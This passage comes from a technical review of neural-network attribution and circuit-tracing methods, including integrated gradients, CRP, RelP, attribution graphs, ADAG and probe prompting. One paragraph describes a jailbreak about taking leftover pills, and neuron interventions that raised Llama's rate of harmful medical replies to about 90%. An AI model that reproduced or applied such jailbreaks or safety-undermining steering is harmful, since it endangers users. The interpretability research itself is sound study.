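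But a straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input, and the attributions depend on which path is used, a property called path dependence. If $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0 and $x_1$ gets no credit. When $x_2$ follows, the output rises to 1 and $x_2$ gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives all the credit to $x_1$.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total |
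|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1$ switched on first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ switched on first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The methods in the last three rows all satisfy completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in the output between baseline and input. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. However, completeness doesn't determine which path to use.

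Averaging over every possible order also gives 0.5 each here, but it doesn't always match integrated gradients. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, one going from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reaches 1, while averaging the orders splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but their practical case for integrated gradients is stronger. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and far too many orders to try them all, whereas integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

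They also argued that only path methods meet a short list of reasonable requirements, including completeness, and that also requiring interchangeable inputs to be treated alike leaves only the straight-line path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a gap in this argument. It relies on a theorem from economics research on cost sharing that covers only functions that never decrease as their inputs rise, whereas a neural network's output often does. An extra requirement repairs the claim about path methods, but Lundstrom and colleagues also point to workable paths besides the straight line that treat interchangeable inputs alike.

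The choice of baseline also affects the scores. With a black image as the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get a score of zero even when they depict the object, such as a blackbird. Some researchers average the results over several baselines. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from choices like these that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline and path along with the scores.

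*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of integrated gradients for hidden units, but these do not necessarily keep the original guarantees. One version moves a single unit from its baseline to its actual value while the input stays the same. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were hidden units, this version would give each an attribution of 1, and the total would be 2 again.

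Olah and colleagues did not think path dependence dominated their results. In their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to pixels, though they reported no measurements of this. They suggested that displays could show users how much each score depends on the path.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces CRP, a method that produces a separate heatmap for each concept, whereas an ordinary heatmap merges them. CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and divides it among the units below, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

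The divided score is called relevance. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ supplied $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ of its total $z_j$, then $i$ receives the same proportion of the relevance:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

If a unit has relevance 6 and received a contribution of 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes relevance of 4 back to the first and 2 back to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

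CRP adds one step. The user chooses a channel $c$, and the software sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero before continuing downwards:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for the others. Suppose a relevance of 10 for "dog" reaches a layer, with 6 going to a fur channel, 3 to an eye channel and 1 to the rest. If the user selects fur, only the 6 continues to the pixels. The heatmap shows where the fur was, and its values add up to 6, the fur channel's contribution.

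The same backward flow shows what a concept is made of. The user can stop at a lower layer, before the flow reaches the pixels, and add up the relevance that each channel there receives. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a channel they named "animal on branch" in the image classifier VGG-16, using a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. The relevance flowed to lower channels for horizontal wood, brown knobbly surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. This breakdown applies only to that photograph, because the proportions depend on the activations it produces.

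Channels that seem redundant from their activations can have opposite effects on the output. Four channels in another version of VGG-16 all responded to buttons and were active in similar parts of the same images. For the class "remote control", the two that responded more to round buttons had positive relevance, while one that responded more to keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". NeuroCartography groups channels by where they are active, so it could easily put all four together.

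Researchers can also choose examples to illustrate a channel by relevance instead of activation. When Achtibat and colleagues looked at what most activated several channels that contributed to the class "safe", the channels seemed to detect white strokes. The images in which the channels were most relevant mainly showed written characters, including watermarks on photographs of safes. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark area to zero, the network still recognized the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant, and found that several, such as "whistle" and "mosquito net", relied on similar watermarks. The same channel also helped detect a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the watermark problem could harm recognition of other classes.

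In a user study with 25 participants per type of explanation, people judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier's answer. Those who saw CRP heatmaps and examples were right 89% of the time when the border mattered and 73% when it didn't. Those who saw integrated gradients were right 54% and 50% of the time, close to guessing, yet they were the most confident group. Participants rated CRP lowest for clarity. They knew which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help people discover an unfamiliar one.

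Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function, because the way it divides relevance depends on how each network is built. This is a serious flaw in a method for explaining which inputs matter, but it is less serious for a user who wants to know how one particular network reaches its output.

### RelP, the version for language models

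*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapts relevance propagation to transformers. RelP, short for relevance patching, changes only the gradient calculation and leaves the model's forward computation alone. Arora and colleagues were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. A neuron's score is still its activation times a gradient, but the gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model that is valid for one input.

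Much of the simplification consists of freezing nonlinear steps, which means treating part of each step as a fixed number. The SiLU activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. At $x = -1.28$ this multiplier is about 0.22, so the output is about −0.28, but the gradient is zero because the curve is at its lowest point. An ordinary gradient would therefore give the input no credit, even though it produced the output. With the multiplier frozen at 0.22, the input gets credit for the full −0.28.

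Transformers also repeatedly rescale the residual stream by dividing it by its overall size. Doubling every number in the vector therefore doesn't change the result, so the ordinary attributions sum to zero. For the vector (3, 4), the first number becomes 0.85 after rescaling, and its attributions to the original 3 and 4 are 0.54 and −0.54. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, so the 3 gets the full 0.85.

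Attention needs similar treatment. An attention block adds up vectors called values from the current and earlier tokens, each multiplied by an attention weight. It computes the weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each of these tokens. The input therefore affects the result through both the values and the weights, and the interaction between them can stop the attributions from adding up to the total effect. RelP freezes the weights, so no gradient flows through the queries and keys. A researcher can then see what information the block moved, but not why it took that information from one token instead of another.

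RelP's last change halves the gradient where two numbers are multiplied. In a SwiGLU block, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. If they are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but activation times gradient credits each number with 6 (3 × 2 and 2 × 3), for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each number 3, for a total of 6. Without this correction, the error would double at every such block, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times too much credit.

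Arora and colleagues prove that with these changes the attributions add up to the output, without the repeated gradient calculations that integrated gradients needs. Their proof covers blocks like those in Llama, which have no added constants. RelP would still attribute 1 to each input of $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, because the frozen multiplier there is 1 and the constant −1 receives no attribution.

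#### How well RelP predicts interventions

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the scores against activation patching, an intervention that replaces a component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt and measures the change in the output. They used 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving something to another, with the two names swapped. The older linear estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the ordinary gradient by the difference between the two activations. RelP uses the same difference with its modified gradient. These are some of the correlations with the measured effects:

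| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP was better in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. But its correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the near-perfect results for GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models. These experiments also left out the rule for attention.

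On Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP generally picked out the neurons behind subject-verb agreement better than integrated gradients did, using one backward pass instead of ten. The advantage was smaller for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On a five-task benchmark for these larger components, RelP and a plain linear estimate had the same average error.

A high score is therefore a reason to test a neuron. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They gave the small model Pythia-1b sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and used RelP to rank the neurons that favoured "is" over "are". They then replaced the top neurons' activations with their averages to see whether the preference disappeared, and with their values from "The keys to the cabinet" to see whether it reversed. They narrowed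 the set further to 18 neurons and one attention head that carried most of the signal.

#### From neuron to neuron and token to token

RelP can also measure how one neuron affects a later one, using the later neuron's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The direct effect passes through the residual stream alone, while the total effect also includes paths through neurons in the MLP blocks between the two. Blocking the gradient at those blocks leaves only the direct effect. Arora and colleagues found that connections chosen by direct effect preserved the model's behaviour better than those chosen by total effect. Using direct effects also avoids counting the same influence again at each intermediate neuron, which is useful when combining many attributions into a graph.

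Attribution by position works in language models too, with tokens in place of grid cells. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the activations of 128 randomly chosen neurons per layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token's logit was at an earlier token than the one where the model made its prediction. A researcher who looks only at the words around a neuron's strongest activation, or only at the tokens its output vector promotes, can miss these long-range effects.

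## Attribution graphs and how they are condensed

Researchers can combine many attributions into an attribution graph, whose nodes are parts of a network and whose edges show how much one part contributed to another. The graph for a short prompt to a language model can have millions of edges, so researchers prune most of it and merge similar nodes into supernodes. Until recently, they merged the nodes by hand.

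### Summit: one graph for a whole class

Early attribution graphs summarized classes of images. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) produced one for each of the 1,000 classes that GoogLeNet recognizes. The nodes are channels, and the software picks them by weight, which is the number of images in the class for which a channel is among the most active in its layer. To find the most active channels for an image, the software takes each channel's highest activation anywhere in the image, then lists the channels from the strongest down until they account for 3% of the layer's total. In mixed4d, this is at most about 16 of the 528 channels.

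The software also uses counts to determine the graph's edges. A channel's activations are computed from a sum of contributions, one from each channel in the layer below. For each channel and image, the software records the five largest contributors. The weight of an edge between two channels is the number of images for which the lower channel was among the upper channel's five largest contributors.

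The resulting graph has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand edges. Summit shrinks it with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. The algorithm works like a random walk that follows heavier edges more often and occasionally jumps to a channel chosen according to its weight. A channel's score rises with the number of times the walk visits it. In each layer, Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total.

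The graph for the tench, a fish, has detectors for fingers, hands and people in its early layers, but none for fish until layer mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most of them show a person holding the fish. They then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph has no people detectors and few detectors for parts of a fish. Most of its channels respond to textures such as stripes and quills.

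Summit measures activity and local contributions, not effects on the class score, so its graphs can include irrelevant channels. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were strongly active whatever the image showed, including one that responds to the image's frame. These channels appeared in the graphs of many classes until the researchers excluded them. Summit also combines counts across images, so a graph can contain a path that GoogLeNet never used on any single image. For example, one edge may be common in photographs of tench in someone's hands, and the next in photographs of tench in water.

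### Replacing the MLP blocks

A graph for a single input avoids this mixing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a way to build one for a language model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt in the second paper was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorized a direct link between the two cities.

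The nodes come from a cross-layer transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, it reads the input to each MLP block and turns it into a few active features. But each feature has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one, so it can contribute to all of their outputs. The estimated output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

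$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

The extra decoders make the graphs shorter. If a model strengthens its representation of Texas in five successive MLP blocks, ordinary transcoders may need a chain of five Texas features, where one cross-layer feature could be enough. But the extra decoders also take more memory, since a model with 26 layers needs 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than ordinary ones even with the same number of parameters,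 though not dramatically.

Substituting these estimates for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, made the same top prediction as the original about half the time. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

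A local replacement model matches the original model exactly on one prompt. It holds the attention weights and the divisors used for rescaling fixed at their values from the original model's run, much as RelP does. It also adds an error term to each MLP output, equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's estimate. The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms would produce the same match even if the transcoder's features were never active.

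### Nodes and edges

The graph has a node for each input token, each active feature at each token, each error term, and each likely output token. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly the source's decoder directions reach the target's encoder direction, either directly through the residual stream or through attention. This weight excludes routes through other features, which have their own edges. The incoming edges add up to $h_t$, the target's input before the threshold. For example, if a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a capital feature, 0.5 from a Dallas feature and −0.5 from an error node, its input is 5.

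Each edge weight is again activation times gradient, but here the estimate is exact because the local replacement model is linear between features. This exactness applies only to the local replacement model, and the original model may behave differently once an activation is changed.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards stops at the first one it reaches. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report in their part of *The Circuits Research Landscape* that in many cases error nodes are so common that they block the important paths. Researchers measure this with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared several transcoder designs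 on 100 prompts, and the best one reached 0.902 for completeness but only 0.617 for replacement. Small losses at each step compound along a path, so if 90% of the input at every node comes from features, only 59% (0.9⁵) of the influence remains after five steps.

### Pruning by cumulative influence

Around a hundred features may be active at each token, and most barely affect the output. An edge shows only a direct effect, so the software first estimates each node's total influence on the output through all paths. It divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along each path to the output and adds the products. If a Texas feature supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 50% of the input to the "Austin" logit, this path gives the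 Texas feature an influence of 0.3. A direct edge from the Texas feature to the logit with a share of 0.05 would raise its influence to 0.35.

The software then sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they reach a chosen share of the total. If five nodes hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8% of the influence, a threshold of 80% keeps the first three. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for building these graphs, and its example keeps 80% of the influence for nodes and 95% for edges. With the default settings in *Circuit Tracing*, pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes, with a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained.

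Graphs for long prompts need pruning before all their edges are computed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges only for the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs take up too much memory.

The pruning threshold largely determines how many features a researcher sees. For the Dallas prompt in the small open model Gemma-2-2B, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) kept 1,182 features after pruning. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) pruned much more heavily and kept 42, though it also used different transcoders.

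### Supernodes made by hand

Many of the remaining features have nearly the same role. In a prompt about a made-up organisation called the National Digital Analytics Group, Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for completing the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merged them into one supernode, though another prompt might require keeping them separate. They also included some polysemantic features in supernodes if one of their meanings was relevant, such as a feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode that responded more strongly to "synergy".

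For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues made supernodes that included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The features in a "say" supernode promote a word as the next token rather than respond to it. In the condensed graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" both lead towards "say Austin". Another path leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. The model therefore seems to use both the two-step route through Texas and a direct association.

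The researchers tested this on the original model by pushing each supernode's activations to the opposite sign. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with words that were not capitals. When the researchers inhibited "Texas" and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

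The last result is the most convincing. The intervention holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so changes in features before that layer have to match the graph's direct effects, but the output could have differed from the graph's prediction. Lindsey and colleagues also settled on their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But the Dallas graph is one of their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

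Annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours, so a thousand graphs would take a full-time researcher six months to a year. Beginners can need much longer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of labelling activations from the Dallas graph. Annotation was still manual when *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder directions and by their edges, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

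### ADAG: grouping by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues published ADAG in April 2026 to automate the whole process. ADAG can start from any attribution graph, but they used graphs of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, built with RelP and without a transcoder. They traced back from the five most likely next tokens and kept the neurons whose attribution was above 0.5% of the sum of those tokens' logits.

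Annotators usually judge a feature by its top-activating examples and by the tokens it promotes, which can miss long-range effects. ADAG instead gives each neuron an attribution profile, made up of two lists of numbers for each prompt. One records how much each input token $x_i$ contributed to the neuron's activation $m$, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token's logit $y_j$:

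$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. ADAG computes the cosine similarity of the input lists, $p$, and of the output lists, $q$, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

The harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high. If two neurons both depend on "Dallas", with $p = 0.9$, but affect different next tokens, with $q = 0.1$, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $q$ is negative and $S$ is zero. ADAG averages $S$ over all the prompts in which both neurons survived pruning.

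Spectral clustering then divides the neurons into groups. It treats the scores as links of different strengths and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. With $D$ for a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others, the method computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,S\,D^{-1/2}$$

and takes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron a position in $k$ dimensions, where strongly linked neurons lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the positions into $k$ clusters. The user has to choose $k$.

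Arora and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on prompts about state capitals, using 16 and 64 clusters. They measured how much the clusters varied in size (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and how often two neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every likely next token. They also computed the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when neurons are more similar to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

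| Method | Size variation (16 / 64 clusters) | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Opposing pairs (16 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG, harmonic mean | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| ADAG, ordinary mean, negative values set to zero | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| k-means on the profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

K-means tended to produce one huge cluster and many tiny ones, and often mixed neurons that promote a token with neurons that suppress it. ADAG avoids both problems, although the harmonic mean was designed to reduce something close to this mixing. ADAG's silhouette scores are low in absolute terms, so many neurons are near the border between two clusters. Another variant scored higher, at 0.27 for 64 clusters, but its clusters were much less even in size.

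#### Describing the supernodes

ADAG averages the profiles in each supernode and has language models describe the result. For the input side, an explainer model writes a description and a simulator model uses it to predict how much each token contributes to the supernode. This follows OpenAI's method for single neurons, which predicts a neuron's activation instead. For the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 describes which next tokens the supernode promotes or suppresses, then predicts these effects from the description alone. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between predicted and actual values and keeps the best of several for each side. Claude Opus 4.6 then combines the two into one label.

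To compare these descriptions with human ones, Arora and colleagues took eight supernodes that people had made by hand for the Dallas prompt. An expert saw the same information as the models. These are the scores for four of the supernodes and the average for all eight:

| Supernode | Input, model | Input, expert | Output, model | Output, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
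| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The models matched the expert on inputs and did clearly better on outputs. But the comparison favours the models, because ADAG wrote 20 descriptions of each supernode and kept the highest-scoring one, while the expert wrote only one. The judge was also a language model, and may work better with another model's wording.

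#### Testing the supernodes

Arora and colleagues then ran the full system with 64 clusters. Before any intervention, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas prompt. Silencing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", the start of another state capital, to 22.1%. Silencing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Silencing most of the other clusters had little effect on the top answers. The two steps therefore appear in Llama as well as in Claude, and this time the grouping and labelling were automatic.

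A harder test used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. In this one, found by Chowdhury and colleagues, a user in a hurry complains of ridiculous advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG grouped the neurons active on many variants of this prompt into 20 supernodes. Without intervention, 28% of 50 replies were harmful. Silencing 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the figure to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies were incoherent. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%.

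Other labels were misleading. Silencing the cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful replies more common, but it eliminated them, and doubling the cluster raised the rate of harmful replies to 38%. Silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised the rate to 56%. ADAG found groups of neurons that control the behaviour, but someone who relied on the labels to decide whether to silence or amplify a cluster would often have chosen wrongly.

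### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried a much simpler approach on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first describes each transcoder feature from five activating texts and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into supernodes in three phases:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and leaves irrelevant features out.
2. It goes through the other features in batches of 50 and adds each one to a group, leaves it out or, rarely, starts a new group.
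3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions separate "Texas" from "say Texas", discourage groups for punctuation or grammar, and make the level of detail depend on the prompt. For the Dallas prompt, neighbouring southern states might share a supernode while Texas has its own. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents for 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for about 585 features.

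The researchers compared the groups with human-made ones on 15 annotated graphs, using two tests. In the first, a language model reads a description of a supernode and picks which of ten features belongs to it. In the second, it picks which five of ten texts activate the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Correct feature (chance = 10%) | Correct texts (chance = 50%) | Features grouped per graph |
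|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The automatic groups are more coherent than the human ones on the first test and about as coherent on the second. But the first test gives higher scores to groups of features with similar descriptions, which is how the pipeline forms its groups. Human annotators sometimes group features by a shared role that no description would mention, such as starting with "D". The wrong options also come from features the pipeline left out. When the pipeline has processed every feature, the ones left out are mostly irrelevant, which makes the right answer easier to spot and probably explains some of the 93.4%.

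The test on capitals has a clearer right answer. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and checked whether the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step. It found one in 97. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had not grouped, and in the third it contained none. Doubling the activations of these supernodes made the correct answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

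#### Where descriptions fail: arithmetic

The pipeline did badly on addition, for which Ameisen and colleagues had already traced the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On "36+59=", one set of features works out the last digit from 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, with the tens digit intact and the last digit of 9 + 9. (Inhibiting the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, so the pattern is not perfect.)

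Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model sort the names of the 1,885 supernodes it produced. About 65% of the names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, and 29% referred to some kind of number as output. Only 12, less than 1%, referred to a step in the calculation. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the language model picked the correct feature 87% of the time, well above the score for human groups on the other prompts. A high score shows that a supernode is coherent, but the supernode may still not reveal how the model reached its answer.

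The feature descriptions may be the main problem, because they come from ordinary text, where a feature for sums ending in 5 might look like one for years or prices. Ameisen and colleagues found the addition steps by plotting each feature's activation for every pair of two-digit numbers, which revealed stripes and grids in what had looked like a vague response to digits. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer, its token position, and the edges between features.

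### Probe prompting: rules that can be checked

Birardi and Paulo also test features on inputs chosen for the task. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The software measures every feature's activation on each probe, then uses fixed rules to assign it a role. It applies the first rule that fits:

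| Role | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Detector for one word | The activation peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes |
| "Say X" | Nearly all peaks fall on function words such as "is" or "the", and the feature is in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | The activation is spread across many tokens |
| Broader concept | The feature peaks mainly on content words, or is in one of the earliest layers |

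Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The rules classified one feature as "say capital" because, on the probes, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". In the Dallas prompt, it was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. A researcher who disagrees with a classification can see which threshold determined the label and change it, whereas it is much harder to check why GPT-5 mini made a choice.

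The method placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". These had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53 when only grouped features count as explained. A human-annotated graph for the same prompt had 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic version covers more of the computation, but its supernodes contain 57 features on average instead of four, so checking one by hand takes far longer.

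To test the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one state's answer for another's by suppressing the first state's features and amplifying the second's. When they tried to change the other 49 states' answers to Austin, their supernodes succeeded 40 times and the human ones 38 times. Random features from the same layers never succeeded, and features chosen only for high influence succeeded at most six times. The human supernodes supplied only the Texas side of each swap, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

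In the random control, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did in three of the four subject areas, but rarely led to the intended new answer. A drop in the correct answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that a supernode has the right label. This also applies to Patel and colleagues' results from setting supernodes to zero.

Across all pairs of states, the swaps worked 72.8% of the time. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, after a search for the best strength. Some combinations include a supernode for the answer itself, such as "say Austin". Amplifying it should produce "Austin" even if the model never represented Texas, so a successful swap does not always confirm the intermediate step.

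Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on trial graphs and did not measure how much slightly different thresholds would change the groups. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, and the approach did not transfer cleanly to French.

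## How the parts are combined in one tool

An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt can indicate that one feature affected another. A researcher also needs top-activating examples to learn what the two features respond to, and an intervention to test the effect. In 2018, researchers mostly developed such methods in isolation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats them as parts and sets out a scheme for combining them in one display.

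### The 2018 design scheme

The scheme describes a display by its content, style, layers, atoms and operations. The content is the kind of value shown, usually activations or attributions. The style is the form it takes, such as a feature visualization, a heatmap or an ordinary chart. The designer chooses which layers to include and which atoms to break them into, such as neurons, positions, channels or neuron groups. Operations change what the user sees by filtering out some atoms or moving from one kind of atom to another.

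A semantic dictionary shows the activations of one layer's neurons as feature visualizations. Changing one of these choices produces a different display. Showing attributions to "Labrador retriever" instead of activations puts the same pictures in a new order, and showing neuron groups instead of individual neurons reduces the 528 pictures to a few. Olah and colleagues plot the choices on a grid of layers and atoms so designers can go through the combinations systematically.

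### Comparing two classifications of one image

Their worked example is an interface for finding out why a classifier preferred one label to another. Suppose a photograph shows a Labrador and a tabby cat on a lawn, and these are four of the 528 channels in GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer:

| Channel | Total activation | Attribution to "Labrador retriever" | Attribution to "tabby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
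| Floppy ear | 40 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Striped fur | 35 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Snout | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The interface represents each channel by its feature visualization and filters the channels by their attribution to the two classes. This removes the grass channel, even though it is the most active. The floppy ear channel favours "Labrador retriever" by 1.9, and the striped fur channel favours "tabby" by 1.4. When the user points at a channel, a heatmap over the photograph shows where it was active, so the user can check whether the "floppy ear" channel was active on the dog.

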